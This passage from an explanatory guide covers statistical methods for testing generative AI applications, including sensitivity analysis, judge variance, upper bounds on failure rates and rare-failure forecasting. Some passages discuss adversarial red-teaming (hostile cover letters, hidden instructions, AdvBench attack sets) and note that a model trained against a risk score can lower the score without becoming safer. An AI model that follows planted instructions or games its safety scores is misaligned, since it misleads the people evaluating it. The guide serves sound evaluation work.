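| Misspelt name or country code | The same account of the case |
| Date in an unusual format | The same account, if only one date is possible |
| Negative age | A warning that the age is invalid |
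| Two fields that contradict each other | A warning about the contradiction |
| Nonsense in a field that was empty | A statement that the value is unusable |

High consistency would be good for the first two rows but bad for the rest. An assistant that wrote the same confident account whether the customer's age was 45 or −45 would be ignoring a problem that an investigator needs to know about. Companies running such a test should therefore score the two groups separately. One lesson from the case study is that the assistant's instructions should state how to handle such anomalies.

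Scoring was also difficult here because FinMate's answers had no fixed structure, so Resaro had to write its own programs to extract the facts. If a program misses a fact because the layout has changed, the test wrongly records an omission, which is the error Hua and colleagues warn about.

The case study publishes no scores, so it can guide testing methods but doesn't show that FinMate copes with bad data. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* does report one general finding, that the same language model could pass tests for invented facts in one system and fail them in another, depending on the prompt's structure and the subject matter.

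### Stable answers can be wrong

Application 4 in the table of five counts as consistent, although all four of its answers are wrong.

In the clinical study, the smallest general model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was the most stable by one measure on MedQA, the harder of the two question sets. Rewording changed whether it was right on only 15% of questions. But it was only 29% accurate, when guessing among five options would give 20%. The most accurate model, a medical version of Qwen 3, scored 72%, but rewording affected 37% of its answers, the highest share of any model. A hospital that chose the most stable model would therefore have picked one of the two least accurate. Inaccurate models can score well on stability partly because a model that gets a question wrong under every wording counts as stable on that question.

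A model's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy, so accuracy has to be checked directly. Qwen 2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90% on the same questions but answered 40% of them correctly.

Variation can also be harmless. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compares answers to questions about bird flu over 30 repeats and five rewordings. Average similarity in meaning was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, although free-form answers can differ in phrasing every time. For the hiring assistant, two summaries that state the same facts in different words are equally good. The caution about similarity scores still applies, because one changed word can reverse a medical instruction. The scores also don't measure whether the answers were correct.

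Some sensitivity is necessary. If an applicant has failed the accounting exam instead of passing it, the recommendation should probably change, even though the two applications differ by one word. The company can test this by taking applications that the assistant recommends, making one harmless change and one important change to each, and counting how often the recommendation turns into a rejection:

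| | Harmless rewording | Required qualification deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | 2% | 30% |
| Product B | 8% | 95% |

The company should prefer Product B, although it has a fault to fix in the first column. Product A looks better if the company tests only rewording, but it still recommends 70% of the applicants after they lose a qualification the job requires, so its stability comes partly from not using that information.

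## Finding which part of the application causes the variation

When the hiring assistant's answers vary, the company has to find the cause before it can fix the problem. The system prompt, the order of the retrieved documents, the model's random sampling and the judge can change a result, alone or in combination. Engineers have the same problem with computer simulations of aircraft or nuclear reactors, which depend on many uncertain quantities. They use sensitivity analysis to work out how much of the variation in the result comes from each quantity.

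### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose the company has written two system prompts, A and B. Retrieval can place the job description before the hiring guidelines or after them. The company tries all four combinations on a set of applications and counts a pass when the assistant's recommendation matches the recruiters' decision:

| Pass rate | Job description first | Guidelines first | Average |
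|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Prompt B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The simplest method changes one factor at a time from a fixed starting combination. From the best cell, switching to prompt B lowers the pass rate by 0.20, and switching to guidelines first lowers it by 0.10. If these losses added up, the worst cell would have a pass rate of 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.60. Its actual rate is 0.40, because the document order matters more under prompt B. From the worst cell, reversing the two changes separately raises the pass rate by 0.40 and 0.30. Adding these gains predicts an impossible pass rate of 1.10 for the best cell.

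The method is popular because it requires testing few combinations. With six factors that have two values each, it needs seven combinations, while a full test needs 64. It also shows what would happen if a company changed one thing in its current set-up, which companies often want to know. But the result is local, meaning that it holds only around the chosen starting point.

Global methods vary all the factors over their whole range. The tester then usually has to state how likely each input value is (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025, *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*). Here the company treats all four combinations as equally likely.

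### Sobol' indices

The best-known global method divides the variance of the result among the factors. Let Y be the pass rate, Xᵢ one factor and X₋ᵢ all the other factors. The *first-order Sobol' index* is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, the tester averages Y over the other factors for each value of Xᵢ, takes the variance of those averages, and divides by the total variance. The result is the share of the variance that the factor explains on its own. The *total Sobol' index* adds every interaction that involves the factor:

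Sᴛᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The tester holds the other factors fixed, measures how much Y varies as Xᵢ changes, and averages this over all settings of the other factors.

For the four pass rates, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The cells differ from the overall average of 0.70 by 0.20, 0.10, 0 and −0.30. The total variance is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.035.
2. The two prompt averages, 0.85 and 0.55, each lie 0.15 from 0.70. Their variance is 0.0225, so the prompt explains 64% of the total.
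3. The two order averages, 0.80 and 0.60, each lie 0.10 from 0.70. Their variance is 0.01, so the order explains 29%.
4. The remaining 0.0025, or 7%, comes from the interaction between prompt and order.

The total index is therefore 71% for the prompt and 36% for the order. These add up to 107% because both include the interaction. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting by splitting the interaction equally between the two, which gives 68% and 32%.

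The company should work on the prompt first. Although the interaction's share is only 7%, the company should not dismiss it, because it lowers the worst cell from the predicted 0.60 to 0.40. Variance shares describe the whole table, so an interaction with a small share can still produce the most harmful combination.

Sobol' indices also assume that the inputs vary independently. In practice they may not, for instance if long applications leave less room for the guidelines. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for such cases because these values still add up to the total variance.

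### Adding test items, runs and judges

The pass rates above are averages over many applications. A company that wants to know why individual results vary has to include the applications themselves and the randomness between runs. Romanou and colleagues use a decomposition that does this. Let Y now be 1 if a single answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, D the test item, and P the wording of the prompt:

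Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(E[Y | D, P] | D)] + E[Var(Y | D, P)]

The three terms measure differences in difficulty between items, the effect of wording on a given item, and variation between runs with the same item and wording.

Suppose the company tests two applications with two wordings. The assistant is always right about the first application. It is right about the second in 80% of runs with one wording and 20% with the other.

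| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 0.0625 | 33% |
| Wording | 0.0450 | 24% |
| Run | 0.0800 | 43% |
| Total | 0.1875 | 100% |

The company has to estimate those percentages from a limited number of runs. With few runs per wording, some of the random variation will look like an effect of the wording. Romanou and colleagues treat their estimate for wording as an upper bound.

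The analysis can include judges, retrieval settings and model versions in the same way. Educational researchers have long used generalizability theory for exams that several examiners mark. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate people's responses. Every model rates every response several times under every prompt. The variance between responses is the signal, because good and bad responses should get different scores. The rest is error, and how much of it matters depends on what the tester wants to do with the scores.

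A judge that is equally strict with every summary does not change which of two summaries scores higher, so the company can ignore strictness when choosing between two versions of its assistant. Strictness does matter when the company checks whether the assistant stays under the 3% limit for unfair summaries, because a stricter judge will report more failures. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) therefore keeps the raw scores when it compares language models from different suppliers. Standardising the scores would have removed the differences in strictness.

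Running one judge many times does not show how strict it is compared with others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that agreement between such runs supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. The effects of the prompt and model are the same in every run, so averaging over runs does not remove them.

### Shares reported in recent studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have split the variance of language-model evaluations among sources like these. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses ratings from a panel of model judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) varies the judge and its instructions across several tasks and languages. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeats reasoning tests with different models and problem-solving strategies.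 *The Coin Flip Judge?* separates differences between questions from differences between repeated calls to the judge.

| Study | Reported shares of the variance |
|---|---|
| *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* | Judge 44%, test item within its hazard category 21%, item and judge combined 17%, prompt and judge combined 12% |
| *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, all tasks | Judge 9%, instructions 1%, the two combined 6% |
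| *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, summaries only | Judge 44%, judge and instructions combined 17% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Question 55%, repeated calls 45% |
| *ReasonBENCH* | Repeats about 1%, unexplained 25% to 27%, most of the rest from items, systems, benchmarks and their combinations |

"Combined" means an interaction, for example when one judge is harsh only on certain items. In the AILuminate analysis, the three shares that involve the judge total 73%, and this total stays between 68% and 83% whichever judge the researchers leave out. The prompt and the temperature had almost no effect on their own. Testing only the prompt's average effect would have missed the 12% that arises because judges respond differently to the prompt.

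The judge matters much less in some settings. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, it explained under 1% of the variance on translation, while the language explained 33%. The hiring assistant writes summaries, so the 44% for summaries is more relevant here, although results may differ for job applications.

The 1% for repeats in *ReasonBENCH* measures only how far the average of a whole run shifts from one repeat to the next. As with rewording, opposite changes on individual questions cancel out in that average, and they end up in the unexplained quarter of the variation. These changes matter to an applicant because her application is a single item.

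For three models in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), resampling the responses caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeating the scoring. This seems to contradict the studies in which judges were the largest source of variance, but the benchmark uses the same panel of three judges every time. Its scoring variance therefore leaves out how much the scores would change with a different panel. The researchers expect the ratio to depend on the panel's size and the detail of the scoring instructions.

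Averaging also changes the shares. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between test scenarios were the largest source of variance in a single score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In the overall benchmark score, differences in strictness between judges explained more than 94%. An invented example for the hiring company shows how both can be true. Suppose the variance of a single summary's score is 20, of which 10 comes from the application, 2 from the judge and 8 from repeated calls to the same judge. For the average score of 150 summaries, ignoring interactions, the variance is:

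| Design | Calls to judges | From applications | From judges | From repeated calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call per summary | 150 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.12 |
| One judge, ten calls per summary | 1,500 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.07 |
| Two judges, one call each per summary | 300 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.09 |

The judge causes 10% of the variance of a single score but 94% of the variance of the average, because all 150 summaries share the same judge. Making ten times as many calls would hardly reduce the variance of the average, while adding a second judge would nearly halve it. The most practical use of variance components is to help the company decide how to allocate its next thousand runs. They don't show whether the judges are right, because judges will agree if they misread career breaks in the same way.

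When test items account for a large share of the variation, the judge can also look more reliable than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 74% of the variance in a judge's scores lay between prompts and only 26% between answers to the same prompt. The scores distinguished prompts that tended to get poor answers, but among answers to the same prompt they correlated only weakly with the reference scores, at 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. A hiring company that wants its judge to pick the better of two summaries of the same application should therefore measure the judge's agreement with reference scores within each application.

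*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) looks beyond the judge to the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. One analysis splits the variance in results for five models, each tested with four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. The combination of model and benchmark accounted for 59% of the variance, so a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark. The generalizability coefficient, which would be 1 if the models' relative positions did not depend on the scaffold or benchmark, was 0.25. The researchers estimate that doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise it to about 0.51. With only five models, the uncertainty is very large, and the interval for the coefficient of 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.88. The study gives good reason to distrust a single safety ranking, but it does not establish how unreliable such rankings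 are in general.

### Removing a component

The ablation test described earlier, which runs the hiring assistant with and without its input filter, is also a form of sensitivity analysis, because it treats the filter as a factor with two values, present and absent. Removing one component at a time has the same weakness as changing one factor at a time. This weakness is serious for safeguards because developers often install several against the same risk.

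Suppose the input filter deletes dates of birth, and the system prompt also tells the model not to mention age. The company counts how many summaries mention the applicant's age:

| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction included | 1% | 2% |
| Instruction removed | 2% | 30% |

Removing either safeguard alone adds one percentage point to the rate, so an engineer who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither does much. Removing both would raise the rate to 30%. In the full table, each safeguard explains 35% of the variance on its own, and their interaction explains the other 30%.

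Removing a part of the application can also create a situation that never occurs in use. Without retrieval, the hiring assistant has no job description, and its poor recommendations would show only that it needs one. The company learns more by replacing the right document with last year's version or an irrelevant one, because retrieval could produce either error.

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used a removal test to check Sobol' indices for a very small neural network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. When they retrained the network on only the four measurements ranked most influential, including glucose and body mass index, its accuracy on test patients was about 80%, close to the original 82.5%. With only the other four, its accuracy was about 69%, so the indices had identified useful inputs. But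 retraining lets a network adapt to missing inputs. A hiring company that switches off a filter cannot expect a rented model to adapt in this way.

### What the shares depend on

Variance shares depend on which options the testers tried. Suppose the company had compared prompt A with a close paraphrase instead of with prompt B, and the paraphrase had pass rates of 0.88 and 0.78. The prompt would now explain 4% of the variance and the document order 96%, although the assistant is the same. The total variance would also fall from 0.035 to 0.0026, so the document order would explain most of a very small variance. Testers should report the total variance alongside the shares and list the wordings they tested.

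Some researchers treat their prompts as a sample from a larger population. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does this with three families of prompts and concludes that prompts contribute little variation compared with other sources, even when their interactions with the models are included. Including the interactions is right, but three families are a small sample of the ways people instruct a model, and nobody has a list of all possible prompts from which to draw a random sample.

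Text also has no natural scale. An engineer can raise a temperature by one degree and then by two, but there is no point halfway between two system prompts. This means engineers can't directly apply a shortcut they often use when many runs are impractical. They fit a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator or surrogate, to a modest number of runs and then analyse the approximation. In Francom and Nachtsheim's example, which models a metal's strength under load, an emulator built from 1,000 runs matched a direct method that used two million. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of surrogate, and the standard ones predict a new result from results at nearby inputs or fit a curve through them. The hiring company could use a surrogate for numerical settings such as the model's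 temperature or the number of retrieved documents. To use one for wordings, it would first have to turn the text into numbers, and the answer would depend on how it did that.

That leaves direct testing, where the number of runs grows quickly. With 50 applications, four wordings, two document orders, two model versions and five runs of each combination, the company needs 4,000 responses. If three judges score each response, they produce 12,000 scores. Miao and Matveev used 65,536 sample points for their eight measurements and consider the method practically impossible for large image-recognition networks. A company with a few fixed options per factor needs far fewer because it can try every combination.

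Interactions take the most data to estimate. In the first example, the worst cell was 0.20 below the one-factor prediction. If each cell used 50 different applications, the margin of error on that gap would be about 0.23, so the company could not rule out chance. With 200 per cell, the margin would be about 0.12. Running the same applications through all four cells usually gives a more precise estimate at the same cost.

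### What bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors asked for this kind of analysis long before generative AI. On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models that banks use to approve loans, value assets and measure risk. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is known as SR 11-7.

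The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) advised banks to check, where appropriate, that small changes in inputs keep outputs within an expected range, because unexpectedly large changes can indicate an unstable model. It also recommended varying several inputs at once, to reveal interactions that changing one input at a time would miss, and repeating the analysis periodically after the model goes into use. Managers were expected to plan how to respond to the results, for example by changing the model, relying on it less or limiting its use. The guidance covered models with quantitative outputs, such as credit scores, and did not easily fit applications that produce written summaries.

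On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text is shorter and more general. It still describes testing and comparing alternative assumptions, but no longer mentions sensitivity analysis by name. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

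The exclusion left a gap, and the agencies said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, gave the timing of this request as "in the near future". In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators were already questioning banks privately but were not yet being prescriptive. In September, the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

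On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 left out, and intends to update it regularly. Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, so a simple program that can make payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks may adapt older model risk management principles to systems whose outputs vary between runs or whose suppliers keep updating them. The framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

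## What passed tests show about the failure rate

Suppose the hiring assistant passes every test the company gives it. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can reveal a program's bugs but can never prove that it has none. His example was a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that programmers have to prove from a program's structure that it works.

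*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark has an exception when a function has a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try every one. The hiring company could check its date function on every pair of start and end dates in the past 60 years, about 240 million pairs, and finish the same day. The company cannot do this for the assistant, which accepts any text and may fail tomorrow on an application it handled well today. It also cannot prove anything from the structure of a model it rents. But it can use its tests to estimate an upper limit on how often the assistant fails.

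### The rule of three

The company draws 300 applications at random from those it receives and runs each one once. Recruiters read all 300 summaries and find none unfair. Let p be the true failure rate. Each summary is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 5%, 300 clean results would be a one-in-five-million event. With a rate of 0.1%, they would happen 74% of the time. To find the 95% upper limit, the company looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

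1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

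The limit means that if the rate were 1% or higher, no more than about 5% of such tests would find no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. A test with no failures also gives no useful lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a lower limit of zero when testers see no harmful output.

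The first four rows below use the test sizes that IMDA suggests for narrow and wide topics:

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits make the company's "hard gate" look less strict. If the company tests for negative remarks about health with 50 random applications and blocks release after a single failure, an assistant that passes could still make such remarks about nearly 6% of applicants. That is almost twice the rate the company allows for unfair summaries in general.

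The exact method also works when some tests fail. In 300 tests, the upper limit is 1.6% with one failure, 2.6% with three and just over 3% with four. So the company can accept at most three failures if it wants to be confident that the true rate is below its 3% threshold, even though nine failures would be 3% of the tests.

All of this assumes that whoever scores the outputs notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a drug trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a judge catches only half of the unfair summaries, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean tests doubles to 2%.

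### How many tests a rare failure needs

The same equation gives the number of tests needed to see a failure at least once. If c is the desired chance of seeing one, then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = c, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance | Tests for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
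| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit gives a much lower figure of roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. According to the formula, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts, and a 99.99% chance takes about 92,000.

IMDA refers readers to the report on its testing pilot, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The figure appears there in a short piece by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI, on what testers can learn from self-driving cars. He doesn't explain how he got it. He may have chosen 10,000 because that many prompts would produce one failure on average, or he may have misplaced a decimal point, since 10,000 is about right for a failure rate of 0.1%. The correct number further strengthens his conclusion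 that brute-force testing is impractical for rare failures.

Mohiuddin recommends generating thousands of simulated cases instead, and suggests reporting a failure density, such as one critical failure per 5,000 runs. That figure also needs an upper limit, because one failure in 5,000 random tests is compatible with a true rate nearly five times as high, about one in 1,050.

### How much evidence a clean result gives

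Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the value of a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, depends on how common the failure is. On 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set of harmful requests AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps distinguish between those two rates.

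Kaur also calculates that, for the 1% case, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. A 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate. Dijkstra's asymmetry still holds in another form, because one reproducible failure proves that the application can fail, while no number of clean results can prove that it can't.

Comparing two versions of an application takes many more tests than putting an upper limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520, the chance is only 23%. A company can therefore have enough data to show that its new version fails less than 1% of the time, but far too little to show that it is safer than the old one.

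### When the tests are chosen or alike

The rule of three requires inputs drawn at random from real use, but adversarial testers choose their inputs. If they write 300 hostile cover letters and the assistant resists every one, the 1% limit applies only to cover letters of the kind these testers write. If the assistant misjudges every foreign degree, and all 300 fictitious applicants studied locally, the test will find no failures even if a quarter of real applicants have foreign degrees. Kaur points out that, in general, a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester can justify some link between the two.

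For failures the attacks were meant to cause, such as following a hidden instruction, testers can reasonably assume that ordinary requests are easier to handle and that the failure rate in ordinary use is therefore lower. This reasoning doesn't apply to the foreign degrees, which cause trouble without any attacker.

Kaur compared two public attack sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots to measure how far the sets are from ordinary use. On a measure of shared vocabulary, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, the attack prompts averaged 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real messages. The comparison does not show how closely the sets resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

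Adversarial tests usually break the assumption of independence as well. Kaur counts 100 attempts by one tester as a single trial if each attempt is based on the response to the last. Suppose five testers work separately, make 100 attempts each, and never succeed. Treating these as 500 independent tests would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, while treating them as five trials gives a limit of 45% on the chance that the next tester of similar skill succeeds.

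A few campaigns can still be good evidence if the testers are known to find existing weaknesses. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. When that team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold, because the team is nine times as likely to fail on a safe system as on an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.1). If a second team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, its failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold (0.15 / 0.1). An attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two teams.

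The hiring company could check how good its testers are by planting a weakness in a copy of the assistant, for instance by switching off the step that removes hidden text, and counting how many testers find it. Engineers do much the same when they plant faults in ordinary code to calculate a mutation score. Kaur reports that almost no AI laboratory publishes such a figure.

Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem in tests that nobody adapts along the way. If a company makes 25 variations of each of 12 applications, it has 300 tests but not 300 independent ones, since an assistant that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. The usual correction divides the number of tests by a "design effect":

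effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of variations per original and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 88 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.4%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only 12, and the limit is 22%. The correction is approximate. The company cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the results do not vary, so it has to take ρ from an earlier test with failures or assume a cautious value.

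The upper limit on a failure rate can change considerably depending on what counts as one test. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on its false alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives 0 false alarms in 54 tests and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the lower figure as descriptive.

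Kaur found a less careful example in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and four of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive single responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

### Testing dozens of groups

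IMDA advises breaking down results by attributes such as gender, age and race. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients in the same way as to the whole trial. With two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands, the hiring company would have 48 combined groups. If 300 clean tests are spread evenly across them, each group gets about six, and six clean tests exclude only failure rates above 39%.

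Dozens of comparisons also produce false alarms. Suppose the assistant treats all 48 groups alike, and the company compares each group's interview rate with the overall rate at the usual 5% significance level. It should expect two or three "significant" gaps from chance alone. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁸ = 91%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. A gap then counts only if its p-value is below about 0.1%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large when there is no real difference. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/48, the second with 0.05/47 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

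*PresenceBench* (2026) evaluated how language models adapt to a user's state of mind. Six of 72 responses fell below a minimum safety standard when the models had an added policy for responding to the user, compared with 1 of 72 without it. This sixfold difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.116 before correction and 0.579 after Holm's method). *PresenceBench* reports the counts as a reason for further study and does not claim that the policy made the models less safe.

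Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real discrimination harder to detect. The earlier figure of roughly 290 qualified people per group, for detecting a drop in the true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.7, rises to about 630 when the company corrects for 48 comparisons. Upper limits on failure rates also become weaker. If the company wants 95% confidence that all 48 limits hold at once, the limit for each group rises from the rule of three's 3/n to about 6.9/n.

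The company could name the few most important comparisons in advance and correct only for those. It could then treat any other gap as tentative and check it on new applications, where a gap that arose by chance has only about a 5% probability of being significant again. Applying the strictest correction and ignoring every gap that doesn't pass it would be a mistake, because a missed gap harms applicants, while a false alarm only requires another test.

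### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Few companies can afford 30,000 tests for every kind of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Two applications may both pass, although one would fail once in a million runs and the other once in fifty. The researchers call this chance the input's elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

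1. Measure the probability p for each test input, either by running it many times or by multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each successive token of one chosen harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each one, the share S of all inputs that score higher.
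4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score ψ = −(ln n + b)/a that one input in n should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, whose upper tail is straight on this scale.

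Suppose the hiring company measures 1,000 applications for the chance of a negative remark about health. One in 100 has a chance of at least 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 0.1%, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is three-quarters of its size. If the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold step:

| One application in | Exponent | Chance of a failure in each run | |
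|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

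Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which leaves out every other wording of the same dangerous answer. In a smaller trial, the researchers ran each request 100 to 500 times and checked the answers for a key term. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail must stay straight up to the size of the deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of input that will score highest in use. The second assumption can fail even with a random sample. If one application in 5,000 mentions a workplace injury, and the assistant handles these worst, a test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 100,000 applications would have about 20.

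Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic, and estimated the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to show a large error. They propose retraining a model until its worst cases become predictable, which cut the forecast's squared error on these messages by a factor of about three. They also warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, for instance if the bad output moves to later in the reply.

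Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, however it is worded, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model would need. They first alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the alteration made 100 times as likely counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

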